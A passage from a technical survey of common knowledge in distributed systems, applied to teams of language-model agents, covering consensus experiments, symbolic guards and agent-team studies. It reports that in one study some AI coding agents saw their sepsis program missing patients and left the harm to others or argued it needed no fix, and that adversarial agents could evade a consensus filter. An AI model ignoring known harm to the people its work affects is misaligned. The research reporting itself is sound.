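It is sometimes easier to design agents as if their messages had perfect timing. Halpern and Moses call this internally knowledge consistent if the agents can never discover that the assumption is false. More precisely, suppose we have a rule that assigns beliefs to each agent on the basis of what it has observed. The rule is internally knowledge consistent if there is a subset R′ of the system's runs such that:

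1. in every run in R′, all the beliefs that the rule assigns are true;
2. whatever an agent observes in any run of the system, it could also have observed in a run in R′.

For the muddy children, R′ contains the runs in which they all understand their father at the same instant. If nothing in the game can reveal a slight difference in timing, the children can safely reason as if there were none.

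The same applies to the alert that takes one or two seconds. Suppose A and B assume that it always takes one. If it actually takes two, A has no evidence of this, and B's observations fit an alert sent one second later than A actually sent it. But if B replies with the arrival time, A will discover the extra second, and the assumption will no longer be internally consistent.

This condition prevents the agents from making contradictory observations, but the plant can still be damaged. When the alert takes two seconds, A acts one second before B. If a one-second gap is enough to burst a pipe, the pipe will burst even if neither agent can detect the gap. The assumption is safer for protocols in which only the order of events matters. Halpern and Moses' example is a protocol that runs in phases, with no message ever arriving in the wrong phase.

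### Common knowledge tied to events

The looser definitions still refer to time or clocks. *Common Knowledge, Regained* (Gonczarowski and Moses, 2024) instead ties each agent's knowledge to a local event, one that the agent always notices when it happens, such as sending or receiving a message.

One of their examples is a note sent between two cities by carrier pigeon. The pigeon always arrives, after a flight of between seven and eight hours. When the sender releases it, she knows that the receiver will know what the note says when it arrives. He will then know that she knew this when she released the pigeon, and so on without end. The note is therefore common knowledge between the sender as she sends it and the receiver as he receives it, although it does not become common knowledge for both at any single moment.

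To define event-based common knowledge between A and B, we choose a local event for each agent. "A knows p at its event" means that the event happens during the run and that A knows p whenever it happens. We write E@ p if this is true of every agent. Event-based common knowledge of p, written C@ p, means that E@ p, E@ E@ p and every further level hold. Equivalently, C@ p is the greatest fixpoint of X = E@(p and X). Whether C@ p holds depends on the whole run, but if it holds, each agent knows this when its own event happens.

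For ordinary common knowledge of the one-or-two-second alert, the chain of linked runs at second 3 ended in one where A had not yet sent the alert. For event-based common knowledge, we link two runs only if A cannot tell them apart when it sends the alert, or B cannot tell them apart when it receives one. The chain still reaches runs in which A sends the alert much later, but it can't reach a run with no alert, because neither event happens there. So "A sends an alert at some point in this run" is true in every run in the chain.

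### The induction rule and co-occurrence

Gonczarowski and Moses give an induction rule that replaces the infinite list of levels with one check, whether E@ p holds whenever p is true. If it does, C@ p also holds whenever p is true. For the alert, let p be "A sends an alert at some point in this run". If p is true, A knows it when sending the alert. The alert is certain to arrive, and B knows p when it does. So E@ p holds whenever p is true, and therefore C@ p does too.

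They also identify when communication creates this kind of knowledge. Two events co-occur if, in every run, either both happen, possibly hours apart, or neither does. Suppose one of the chosen events happens only in runs where p is true. Then the events co-occur if and only if p is event-based common knowledge whenever any of them happens.

Sending and receiving a message co-occur exactly when delivery is guaranteed. In the earlier example with four runs, A sends an alert in r1 but B never receives it. When A sends the alert, it cannot rule out r1, so the hazard is not event-based common knowledge even in r3, where both messages arrive. Reducing the chance of loss to one in a million would not change this. Gonczarowski and Moses do not see this as a fault, because the useful consequences of common knowledge also fail when delivery is uncertain.

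Gonczarowski and Moses say that their definition resolves the paradox that Halpern and Moses discovered. It does so for coordination that doesn't have to be simultaneous. But the original impossibility result still stands, and Gonczarowski and Moses prove a version of it themselves. Two agents that must shut a line at the same instant still need ordinary common knowledge.

### Agreement between agents that learn at different times

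Aumann's agreement theorem also holds for event-based common knowledge. Suppose two agents start from the same probabilities, and each makes an estimate when its own local event happens, at most once per run. If these estimates are event-based common knowledge, they must be equal.

We can adapt Aumann's proof by replacing his common-knowledge set with the set of runs in which the estimates are event-based common knowledge. For each agent, we then divide this set into cells, grouping together runs in which the agent has observed the same things by the time of its own event.

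The estimates must concern something that doesn't change during the run. Suppose A writes "it is raining today" on a rainy Monday and the message reaches B on a sunny Tuesday. A's estimate of rain today is 1 and B's is 0, even though both estimates may be event-based common knowledge. The statement "it rains on Monday" avoids this problem because its truth doesn't change between the two days.

The theorem matters for agents that exchange estimates until they agree. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that two people who do this will eventually have common knowledge of their estimates, which will then be equal. Their model has no uncertainty about timing, and adding even a little prevents ordinary common knowledge. Gonczarowski and Moses prove that event-based common knowledge still arises in finite time if delivery is certain, each agent's delay stays the same during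 a run, there are finitely many possible starting situations, and each message includes its own sending time and that of the message it answers. The agents' clocks don't have to agree, because the agents can calculate the total round-trip delay from these times even if neither can tell how much of it occurred in each direction.

### A coordinated attack with different deadlines

Gonczarowski and Moses also study attacks that the players don't have to start together. Their game runs from period 0 to period 99. An attack succeeds only if conditions are favourable, the first player starts by period 49 and the second starts by period 99. Each player gets 1 if the attack succeeds, 0 if nobody attacks and an infinite loss if an attack fails. The versions of the game differ in what each player observes and how long messages take.

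In one version, only the first player observes the conditions, and a message to the second player takes 50 or 51 periods. The first player can report good conditions and start the attack at once, and the second player starts when the report arrives. The attack always succeeds, even though at the first player's deadline the second player does not yet know that conditions are good.

In another version, the first player's messages take 1 to 99 periods or never arrive, while replies always arrive within three periods. The second player starts an attack only if the report arrives early enough for a reply to reach the first player in time, and the first player waits for that reply. The first message is unreliable, but "the report arrives early enough" and "the first player receives the reply" still co-occur. Agents can therefore make up for an unreliable message if the next one is certain to arrive.

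One rule covers the best strategies in every version, though they seem different. Each player keeps sending everything it has learned. The rule considers pairs of events, one for each player, for which it is event-based common knowledge that conditions are good and that both events happen before the players' deadlines. A player attacks as soon as its own event in any such pair happens. Gonczarowski and Moses prove that these strategies form an equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain by changing its strategy alone, and that no other strategies that rule out failed attacks do better. For finite losses, they describe a similar probabilistic result.

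### Common p-belief

When message delivery is likely but not certain, we can require agents to believe a fact with high probability instead of knowing it. *Common p-Belief* (Kajii and Morris, 1997) defines a fact as common p-belief if each agent assigns it probability at least p, each assigns probability at least p to all of them doing so, and so on. Common 1-belief is essentially ordinary common knowledge.

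Common p-belief, like common knowledge, has an equivalent fixpoint definition, which Dov Monderer and Dov Samet introduced in 1989. An event is p-evident if, whenever it is true, every agent assigns it probability at least p. A fact is common p-belief when some p-evident event is true and, whenever that event is true, every agent also assigns the fact probability at least p.

For example, suppose A detects a hazard and sends B one alert, which has a 1% chance of being lost. B sends no reply. If the alert arrives, B is certain that it did and A is 99% sure, so "the alert arrived" is 0.99-evident. Both agents are also certain of the hazard whenever the alert arrives. The hazard is then common 0.99-belief, but not common knowledge.

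*Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (Morris and Shin, 1996) surveys the uses of common p-belief. In games with finitely many players and actions, if agents can coordinate when the structure of the game is common knowledge, they can approximately coordinate when it is common p-belief for some p close enough to 1. For self-interested agents, common p-belief is also necessary for approximate coordination.

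Morris and Shin find an exception when agents have to match one another's choices from a continuous range and the best choice depends on circumstances. Agents with common knowledge of the circumstances can always make the best choice, but if they have only common p-belief, however close p is to 1, the only equilibrium is to make the same choice whatever the circumstances.

Agreement weakens more gradually. If two agents' estimates are common p-belief instead of common knowledge, the estimates can differ by at most 1 − p.

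### The electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows that trying to raise p by confirming each message can make coordination impossible. In the game, two players have to coordinate in one of two possible situations, and only one player learns which it is. Morris and Shin present it as a coordinated attack, which we can work through with numbers.

There is a 90% chance that the enemy is unprepared. General 1 knows whether the enemy is unprepared, and sends General 2 a message if so. Each general confirms every message that arrives, including confirmations, and each message has a 1% chance of being lost. A general who stays in camp gets 0. A general who attacks gets 1 if the enemy is unprepared and the other general also attacks, and −10 otherwise.

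| What happens | Probability |
|---|---|
| The enemy is prepared, so there are no messages | 10% |
| The enemy is unprepared, but the first message goes missing | 0.9% |
| The first message arrives, but General 2's confirmation goes missing | 0.891% |
| The first two messages arrive, but the third goes missing | 0.882% |
| At least three messages arrive | 87.327% |

We can now work out what each general will do:

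1. If General 2 receives nothing, there is a 92% chance that the enemy is prepared (10 out of 10.9). General 2 stays in camp.
2. If General 1 sends a message but gets no confirmation, there is a 50.25% chance that the message itself went missing (0.9 out of 1.791). In that case General 2 stays in camp. Attacking would give General 1 an average of −4.5 at best, so General 1 stays too.
3. If General 2 receives the first message but no answer to the confirmation, there is a 50.25% chance that the confirmation went missing. In that case General 1 stays in camp, so General 2 does as well.

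The same reasoning applies at every later step, because a general's last message is always slightly more likely to have been lost than the reply to it. So neither general ever attacks, even though there is an 82% chance that at least 20 messages arrive if the enemy is unprepared. After that many messages, the generals have many levels of "everyone knows", but "the enemy is unprepared" is not common p-belief for any p of 1/2 or more.

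The generals can coordinate if they don't use confirmations. General 1 sends a single message, which has a 99% chance of arriving, and General 2 attacks on receiving it. General 1's expected payoff from attacking is then 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 10 = 0.89, which is better than staying in camp. If the generals did use confirmations, General 1 would have a reason to hold back when one didn't arrive.

Morris and Shin show that the confirmations do no harm if the generals reliably follow orders. Under the best orders, General 1 attacks whenever the enemy is unprepared, and General 2 attacks after receiving at least one message. With the numbers above, the generals attack together 89.1% of the time, and General 1 attacks alone 0.9% of the time. Agents therefore need common p-belief to coordinate with high probability if they reconsider their orders after each message, but not if they follow fixed rules.

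*Faulty Communication* finds that the result also holds under more realistic timing and in groups of more than two players who meet publicly but never all at once.

Noisy observations can also prevent common p-belief. In an example from Kajii and Morris, two people each observe a number on a circular scale, and each knows that the other's number is within a small distance of their own. The fact in question is that both numbers lie outside some section of the scale. Someone whose number is at the edge of the section thinks the other's number is about as likely to be inside it as outside. Excluding such cases widens the section slightly, and the same problem arises at its new edges. For any p above 1/2 and a small enough error, the fact is therefore never common p-belief. If the two numbers are always equal, it is common p-belief whenever it is true.

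### Do real people need common knowledge to coordinate?

In *Two Paradoxes of Common Knowledge*, Lederman (2017) finds it bizarre that generals who have exchanged seventeen messages should still refuse to attack. In experiments on similar games, many people take the risk after a finite number of messages.

Lederman attributes the generals' failure to attack to the assumption that they have common belief in each other's rationality. Here, a rational general attacks only if he believes the other will. Lederman proves that two rational generals with only a finite number of levels of belief in each other's rationality can attack without common belief that they will.

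Lederman's model helps explain what people do, but it is less useful to a designer who must rule out a lone attack. The generals coordinate in the actual situation, but the model includes another possible situation in which only one of them attacks. The system would therefore still fail a specification that requires coordination in every run.

### Which tasks need which level?

A designer can start from the coordination that a task requires and look for the weakest form of knowledge that supports it:

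| Task | Form of knowledge needed | What makes it attainable |
|---|---|---|
| One agent halts when its own work is finished | K, for that agent | Its own observations |
| If one agent halts, all the others eventually do | Eventual common knowledge | Every message arrives at some point |
| All agents halt within ε seconds of one another | Common knowledge within a time bound | A broadcast reaches all of them within ε seconds of one another |
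| Each agent halts when its own clock shows T | Timestamped common knowledge | Limited delays and limited differences between clocks |
| One agent acts as it sends a message and another as it receives it | Event-based common knowledge | That message is certain to arrive |
| Self-interested agents probably act together | Common p-belief | Usually reliable messages, without endless confirmations |
| All agents halt at the same instant | Common knowledge | Exact timing |

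The property "all agents eventually halt" requires eventual common knowledge when one agent's decision to halt obliges the others to halt too, but no shared knowledge when each agent halts only because its own work is finished.

The same distinction explains why computers can reach consensus without common knowledge. In ordinary consensus, all correctly working agents must decide on the same value, but they may do so at different times. Suppose the scheduler in the chemical plant chooses "line 4 first" and writes it in a permanent log. Every other agent will eventually read the log and adopt the first choice it finds there. The scheduler can decide immediately, because it knows that no other agent will decide differently. At that moment the others may not know that there is a decision, so the value is not common knowledge.

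The agents do have eventual common knowledge. Let q be "some agent has decided on line 4 first". If q is true, every agent will eventually make the same decision and will know q when it does. By the induction rule, q is eventual common knowledge. Halpern and Moses apply the same reasoning to Byzantine agreement, where some agents may be faulty. Some protocols guarantee only that all the correct agents eventually decide on the same value, and their decision is eventual common knowledge. "Early stopping" protocols guarantee that the correct agents decide within a fixed time of one another, which gives common knowledge within a time bound.

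Simultaneous agreement also requires all the agents to decide at the same instant. The decision must then be common knowledge, as with the generals' attack. This is why the agents in the FloodSet tests needed common knowledge, which they would not have needed just to choose the same value.

If an agent might never read the log, the group can no longer guarantee that everyone decides. It can still guarantee that no two agents decide differently, since an agent that hasn't read the log does not decide. That may be safe enough for the choice between lines 4 and 5.

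### Which of these can Hyper²LTL express?

We infer the following translations from the definitions of each form of knowledge and of Hyper²LTL. They are not established theorems.

Event-based common knowledge is the easiest to translate, because the events themselves mark the moments at which we compare runs. For each agent i, we link π′ and π″ if:

same_i U (same_i and event_i(π′) and event_i(π″))

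Here same_i means that the two runs agree on everything agent i observes at the current step. The formula requires the runs to look the same to the agent up to a step at which its event happens in both. We start with the actual run, keep adding linked runs to get X, and then check:

∀π′ ∈ X. ◇event_A(π′) and ◇event_B(π′) and φ(π′)

This means that both events happen and φ holds in every run in X, where φ describes a whole run. The rule for building X has the same form as the one for ordinary common knowledge, so the formula belongs to the fixpoint fragment and HySO's approximations should apply. If the agents cannot count steps, we also have to add slowed-down versions of runs, as in the last section.

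Timestamped common knowledge is the special case in which each agent's event is "my clock shows T". For each agent, the formula needs a fact that is true when that agent's clock shows T. If the clocks can differ, an agent's clock may reach T at step 5 of one run and step 6 of another, so we again have to compare runs at different speeds.

For common knowledge within a time bound ε, we can measure ε in steps. If a fact stays true once it becomes true and the agents have perfect recall, everyone knows it within ε steps exactly when everyone will know it ε steps from now. We can therefore build a set of runs, each with one marked step. For each run in the set marked at step t, we add every run that some agent cannot tell from it by step t + ε, marked at step t + ε. We then check that the fact holds at every mark. This construction also fits the fixpoint fragment. A bound in seconds needs a logic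 with real time, unless every step takes a known number of seconds.

Eventual common knowledge is harder because each agent may learn the fact at any moment. For each run in X and each agent, there must be a moment such that every run that looks the same to the agent up to then is also in X. Several moments may work, and each may require adding different runs, so no single rule determines which runs to add. The natural translation therefore uses "there is a set X" from the full logic. This problem does not arise if all runs have the same fixed length, the agents can count steps and forget nothing, and the fact stays true. In that case, an agent that knows the fact at any step still knows it at the last step, so we can check for ordinary common knowledge there.

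Common p-belief depends on how probable the runs are, which Hyper²LTL formulas cannot express. Two plants can have the same set of possible runs even if one loses 1% of alerts and the other loses 60%. Any Hyper²LTL formula has the same truth value for both plants, but the hazard may be common 0.99-belief in only one of them. To express the difference, we would need a logic that assigns probabilities to sets of runs.

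## Do AI agents built on language models fit the logic's idea of an agent?

All the forms of shared knowledge so far treat an agent as knowing everything that follows from what it has observed, whether or not it draws the conclusion. We can apply this definition to a language model because it requires only a record of the text that reaches the model. But under this definition, a team of models can have common knowledge of a hazard that none of them has noticed. Many of the results also assume that agents forget nothing, that what they know is true, that the team's members never change and that the designer can describe everything the agents might do, and agents built on language models can break all of these assumptions.

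### Common knowledge that nobody has noticed

Suppose the plant's three agents all read a shared log at the start of every round. One entry shows 50 kilograms of gas a minute entering line 4 and 47 leaving it. The meters are never wrong, and the two figures differ only when the line leaks, so line 4 leaks in every run with this entry. All three agents can tell these runs from the others. The common-knowledge set therefore contains only runs with a leak, and the leak is common knowledge. But if none of the models compares the two figures, the plant would meet the requirement that hazards become common knowledge while deliveries to the leaking line continued.

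This is the problem of logical omniscience. Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed a remedy in 1988, which *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness* summarises. *Implicit* knowledge is knowledge as we have defined it so far. An agent *explicitly* knows a fact if it implicitly knows it and is aware of it. The designer chooses which formulas each agent is aware of in each state. In the example, all three agents know of the leak only implicitly.

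*Interactive Unawareness Revisited* describes one rule for the list, under which an agent is aware of a formula exactly when it is aware of every basic fact in it. This suits an agent that has never thought of leaks, but not one that thinks about leaks and reasons badly, because the rule still makes the agent a perfect reasoner about any subject it is aware of. If the agent explicitly knows p and that p implies q, then it is aware of both p and q, so it also explicitly knows q.

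Other logics drop this too. In *A Representation of Explicit Knowledge and Epistemic Indistinguishability* (2025), an agent may implicitly know a fact and be aware of it without explicitly knowing it. *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases* (2018) starts from a set of formulas that each agent holds, which need not include their consequences. An agent can then believe one statement but not a logically equivalent one. That seems closest to a language model, which has certain sentences in its input and may or may not draw a conclusion from them.

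Under the rule about basic facts, *explicit* common knowledge of the leak also requires common knowledge that every agent is aware of it. We can derive this by letting a mean "every agent is aware of the leak". Everyone explicitly knows of the leak when E leak and a are both true. Everyone explicitly knows that everyone explicitly knows of it when E² leak, E a and a are true. The next level adds E³ leak and E² a, and so on. All the levels together are equivalent to C(leak and a).

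Hyper²LTL can express this with one more fact for each agent, such as "this agent has acknowledged the leak":

∀π′ ∈ X. leak(π′) and ack₁(π′) and ack₂(π′) and ack₃(π′)

The agents must be able to see one another's acknowledgements, so each has to write one in the log, and the others can read it only in the next round. An acknowledgement is also just evidence of awareness, since a model can write "leak noted" and carry on as before.

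### Agents that forget

A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when an agent's history grows too long, its software usually drops the oldest part or replaces it with a summary. The logic allows for this if we base an agent's knowledge on its current input instead of on everything it has observed. But an agent that forgets can no longer tell apart some runs that it could before, and this can end common knowledge for the whole group. Suppose all the agents read a hazard entry at step 1, and at step 40 a summary of agent B's history leaves it out. B can no longer tell the run from one without a hazard, so the hazard stops being common knowledge, even though agent A remembers it.

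It is enough that B *might* have forgotten. Suppose B still has the entry, but A cannot see when B's software shortens B's history. There is then a chain of two links:

B remembers the hazard ~A B has forgotten the hazard ~B there is no hazard

For agents that forget, it is therefore not enough to test once, d steps after a detection, as the earlier hazard requirement does. The requirement has to test at every step when the agents rely on the information. The simplest remedy is to have the software repeat the entry in every agent's input until the hazard is over. The agents' latest inputs then contain what they need, so the designer can use the clock view, which is also easier to check.

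Information can also be lost when one agent hands work to another. Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, analyses this with the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory which implies that a message can't carry more information about the sender's result than the sender has. The message carries less whenever it omits something relevant. Banu gives the example of a bug fix in three steps of 100 tokens each (a token is a short piece of text). One agent uses 300 tokens. Three agents use 390, because each of the two handovers takes 25 tokens of communication and 20 to reconstruct the missing context. The numbers are invented, but they show why splitting a strictly sequential task can use more tokens without any benefit.

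### Messages that are false or misread

In the logic, whatever an agent knows is true, so an agent cannot learn of a hazard from an alert that may be false. This is correct given the evidence, but it does not describe an agent that believes the alert anyway. Describing that agent requires a logic of belief, in which the runs an agent considers possible need not include the actual one. A group can then have common belief in something false. To adapt the Hyper²LTL formula, we would link each run to the runs that an agent considers possible in it, and start X from the runs one link away from the actual run instead of from the actual run itself.

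An agent can also misread an entry. Suppose an entry states that line 4 is shut, and B takes it to mean line 5. If we define B's observation as the text it received, B counts as knowing that line 4 is shut, even though it will act as if it doesn't. Defining the observation as what B understood would fix this, but no log records what a model understood.

*Logic-Driven Semantic Communication for Resilient Multi-Agent Systems* (Alshammari and Bennis, 2026) allows agents to have false beliefs but requires them to recover. Each agent keeps an explicit list of the situations it considers possible and predicts its next observation. If its predictions are too far off too often, it revises the list. After a disturbance, the group must regain accurate beliefs within a set time and keep them for a set minimum period. The specification uses mutual knowledge, not common knowledge. A designer could set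 the same requirement for language models, but they keep no such list for software to inspect. The designer would have to judge their beliefs from what they write and do.

### Agents that join during a task

An agent may start helper agents during a task, so we can define the group by a condition, such as "every agent now running", instead of a fixed list. The FloodSet tests were similarly limited to agents that had not crashed. When we build the common-knowledge set, we then follow an agent's links only from runs in which that agent is running.

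Uncertainty about who belongs to the group can prevent common knowledge. Suppose A and B are the only agents running, and both have read a hazard entry in the log. A could have started a helper without B's knowledge, so B cannot rule out a run in which a helper exists and has not read the log. That helper could not rule out a run without the hazard. The hazard is therefore not common knowledge, even though every running agent has read about it. The software can prevent this by recording each new agent in the log and including the log in the new agent's first input.

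### Behaviour that varies from run to run

To check a specification, we need to know which runs are possible. A language model usually chooses its words at random, with probabilities it computes from its input, so almost any output is possible unless the software excludes unlikely words. If the designer includes all these outputs, agents can know very little about what a model will do next. Leaving out the unlikely ones makes common knowledge look easier to achieve than it is, as happens when runs are missing from a monitor's logs.

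Making errors rarer does not restore knowledge if they remain possible. *Epistemic-Probabilistic Model for Guarded Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (Nasiri, Arvenaghi and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a logic in which every history has a positive weight and an agent knows a fact when its probability is 1. Changing the weights doesn't change what an agent knows, as long as they all stay positive. An error that happens once in a billion runs therefore rules out knowledge just as an error in half of them does. A designer can settle for common p-belief or add software that makes the dangerous outputs impossible.

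### Tests of what models know about one another

The most direct test of common knowledge among language-model agents is still only a proposal. Song, Hu and colleagues describe it in *Who Knows Who Knows?*, an extended abstract in *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026). Agents explore a grid, work out the colour of a key and have to unlock a door together. A transcript that they can all see contains every message. The agents count as having approximate common knowledge of a fact if three things happen within a time limit:

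- They agree about the fact and about one another's beliefs.
- They acknowledge this in messages such as "I know that you know".
- None of them changes its mind for at least three turns.

In one version the agents chat freely, in another they must state their own beliefs, and in a third they must also state what the others believe. Song and colleagues expect the third version to work best, with at least 90% agreement in beliefs, but they report no measurements.

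If every agent is certain to read the transcript before each turn, the transcript's contents are already common knowledge under the formula in all three versions. The experiment would therefore test something closer to explicit knowledge, namely whether the models draw the conclusion and write it down.

*Beneath the Surface* (2026) found that some models could use knowledge they shared with another player but had trouble recognising that they shared it. In its clue-giving game, two copies of a model received the same stories. When the prompt stated which other player knew the stories, stronger models used them to give less obvious clues. Without that statement, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro showed little sign of working out that they shared the stories, even though they could remember the previous three rounds.

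Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, tested whether models can keep track of who knows what. Two copies of a model each play a person with a profession and must choose the same word from a list without communicating. For a tailor and a surgeon, the words are "fabric", "scalpel", "stitches" and "bicycle". The expected choice depends on what the players know:

| Condition | What the players know | Expected choice |
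|---|---|---|
| Symmetric | Each knows the other's profession | Stitches, which relates to both |
| Asymmetric | The tailor knows that the other player is a surgeon, but the surgeon knows nothing about the tailor | Scalpel |
| Zero knowledge | Neither knows the other's profession | Bicycle, which relates to neither |

Fourteen models played 90 games each. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the expected choice almost every time in the first two conditions. In the asymmetric condition, the other models generally succeeded in only 20% to 30% of games, often because the tailor did not account for the surgeon's ignorance. In the zero-knowledge condition, most models succeeded in 10% to 30% of games when the prompt asked them to consider what the other player knew, and in almost none when it didn't. Even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled without that instruction. In many failed games, the models had described both players'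 knowledge correctly but still chose different words.

Rocca and colleagues say the players in their game have common knowledge of who knows what, but each player reads a separate prompt that states only the first few levels of that knowledge. Even full common knowledge would not determine the choice, because two perfect reasoners could match on any of the four words, and the expected word is just the most natural one. Each model also played only with itself, so the results may overstate how well teams of different models would coordinate. Abrahamsson and colleagues cite work by Hayler and colleagues, who found that leading models coordinate well with copies of themselves but poorly with other models.

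Groups of models also have trouble pooling what they know. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) studies tasks in which some facts go to every agent and others to only one. No agent can find the right answer alone, but the group has distributed knowledge of it. Perfect reasoners would need only one round of discussion, in which everyone stated every fact they had. A single model agent can solve each task when it receives all the facts, so a group's failure points to its communication. According to *Consilience* (2026), which describes a benchmark of 65 such tasks, groups of language models repeat many of the failures of human groups, which talk more about facts everyone has than about facts only one member has. More agents or more rounds of discussion do not guarantee a better answer.

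### Agreement when everyone sees every proposal

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) tested agreement under conditions that should make it easy. Each agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50. In every round, each agent sends all the others a proposal and a reason, and every message arrives. The agents have no preference for any number. They succeed if, within 50 rounds, at least two thirds vote to stop and all the agents hold the same number, which must be one of the starting numbers.

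Only 41.6% of the 600 runs without malicious agents succeeded. Qwen3-14B, the larger of the two models, succeeded in 67.4% of its runs, and Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. Groups of four succeeded in 46.6% of runs, and groups of 16 in 33.3%. Most runs failed because the group ran out of time, not because its agents stopped on different numbers.

By the formula, the proposals become common knowledge in every round, but the agents lacked common knowledge of a strategy. If they also had common knowledge of a rule such as "adopt the lowest proposal", they would agree after one round. Instead, they were told only to look at what most agents were proposing and help the group to agree, and at the start there was usually no popular number to move towards.

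Qwen3-14B's success rate was 75.4% when the prompt did not mention malicious agents and 59.1% when it said they might be present, though there were none in either case. This detail fits the logic well, because the warning alone made agreement harder by adding possibilities that the agents could not rule out.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tried to supply part of the missing strategy in software. They used a similar game with 15 honest agents, all running on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, and B malicious agents that tried to pull the group apart. A classical theorem states that some method guarantees agreement whenever the total number of agents is at least 3B + 1, which here allows up to seven malicious agents. The models often failed well below that limit. In ten trials with two malicious agents, they agreed 80% of the time at a sampling temperature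 of 0.3, 10% at 0.5 and never at 0.7. (A higher temperature makes a model's choices more random.)

Anand and Pappas then added a filter that removes the B highest and B lowest proposals before each agent sees them. Agreement rose to about 100%. The filter worked even when it removed six from each end regardless of how many malicious agents there were:

| Malicious agents | Agreement without the filter | Agreement with the filter |
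|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

The filter removes extreme proposals, so each agent gets less information. A perfect reasoner could ignore those proposals by itself, so under the logic the filter cannot help it know more. The filter helps these models because it carries out part of a good strategy for them. However, the malicious agents in the test pushed towards the extremes that the filter removes, and Anand and Pappas note that a subtler attacker could evade it.

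Both studies used small models, and today's best models are far more capable. The results show that agents can fail to agree even when they share every proposal, but they don't measure how often current models would fail.

### When nobody in the team takes responsibility

More capable models do not always make better teams. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, they had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, which is fatal in the task if missed. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating even 27 of them at $4,000 each costs an average of $1,080 per patient. The agents knew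 both goals and had to choose between safety and cost.

The teams usually chose less safety. The table shows how much various changes to the basic team raised the share of sepsis cases caught, in percentage points, with about 30 runs for each combination:

| Change | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.6 | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace the team with one agent | 59.5 | 35.7 | 34.8 | 0.9 | 4.7 |
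| Add a group chat | 54.2 | 15.9 | −2.8 | 0.3 | 6.3 |
| Share a safety document | 53.5 | 15.8 | 7.3 | 5.3 | 10.5 |
| Name a safety lead | 78.9 | 23.1 | 37.6 | 15.9 | −0.6 |
| Share the document and name a lead | 84.2 | 29.0 | 36.1 | 19.1 | 10.9 |

The safety lead is a coder who is responsible for the safety of the whole program and may change any part of it. Teams reliably matched single agents only when they had both a lead and a document. Reviewing one another's work was not enough, nor was making every coder personally responsible for safety.

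To find out why, Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program on real data, saw that it was missing patients and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than single agents. Some agents saw the harm and left it to others, or argued that it did not need fixing. In a statistical analysis of 1,054 runs, single agents caught 24.1 percentage points more cases than teams, but only 3.9 points more after accounting for these three behaviours. Social psychologists call this pattern diffusion of responsibility. (The analysis cannot prove that the behaviours caused the difference, because the experiment did not assign them at random.)

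Awareness logic covers only part of this. The coders shared all their files, so if the program was ordinary code, its errors on the training data followed from files that every coder could open. When no agent ran the test, the team knew of those errors at best implicitly. But an agent that saw the program miss patients had explicit knowledge, and no definition of knowledge explains why it did nothing.

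The safety document is the closest thing in the experiment to a public announcement, because every coder received it. It raised the share of cases caught by 15.2 points on average. Only 6% of that gain came from more testing, discovery or repair, whereas the gain from the safety lead came mostly from those three behaviours. Srinivasan and colleagues infer that the document made coders more cautious within their own parts of the program.

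A second task, in which agents built a news recommender that should avoid misinformation, supports this explanation less well. The gap between teams and single agents was only 3 points for Mythos Preview, the most capable model, and 12 to 17 points for the others. The lead and the document together were again the most reliable change, but the lead alone added only 1.5 points on average. Testing, discovery and repair accounted for 16% of the gap, a share that was not statistically significant.

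### A guard that checks knowledge before an action

Nasiri and colleagues propose to control what agents do with a symbolic guard, a program that checks each action against explicit rules:

1. The language model proposes an action in a fixed format, such as "call agent b".
2. The guard looks up what must be true for that action, including what the agent must or must not know. It checks this against an exact record of the system's state, not against the model's own summary.
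3. If the condition holds, the software updates the record and carries out the action. Otherwise, the guard refuses and reports which condition failed.

In one example, three agents start with one secret each, and a call lets two agents exchange all the secrets they have. Agent a may call b only if a does not yet know b's secret. The guard permits a's first call to b, after which each knows the other's secret, and blocks a second. To apply this kind of rule, the guard must also track calls that a did not take part in. For example, when a calls c, a learns c's secret, and also learns b's if b has already called c.

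A guard of this kind could enforce the plant's requirement that no agent act until clearance is common knowledge, whatever actions the models generated. Nasiri and colleagues prove that an algorithm can always check conditions about one agent's knowledge of a plain fact, such as "a knows b's secret". Their proof does not cover "a knows that b knows" or common knowledge, although the logic it builds on allows common knowledge of plain facts. Their design lists announcements, the obvious way to create common knowledge, as a type of action but gives no rule for how they change what agents know. The design also assumes a fixed set of agents, and Nasiri and colleagues have not yet reported results from an implementation.

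A guard can block an action, but it cannot make a model propose one. Nasiri and colleagues prove a limit on the average time a team takes to reach its goal, which depends on how often the model proposes useful actions. Suppose the team is r steps from its goal. If the model proposes a useful, permitted action with probability at least ε on each turn, and nothing undoes the team's progress, the team needs at most r/ε turns on average. With five steps left and ε = 0.2, the limit is 25 turns. If the model might never propose such an action, there is no limit.

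Blocking an action is sometimes enough. For example, a guard could block the release of the sepsis program until an agent had tested it on real data. But if a line is leaking, blocking every action makes things worse.

### Does the wiring determine what a group can know?

Banu claims that the connections between agents determine which kinds of group knowledge they can attain. An agent's view consists of the values that arrive through its connections, and K, E, C and distributed knowledge then have their usual definitions. A designer can therefore compare designs before choosing any models. For example, a central agent that receives every worker's result knows whatever those results together imply, but the workers do not unless it reports back.

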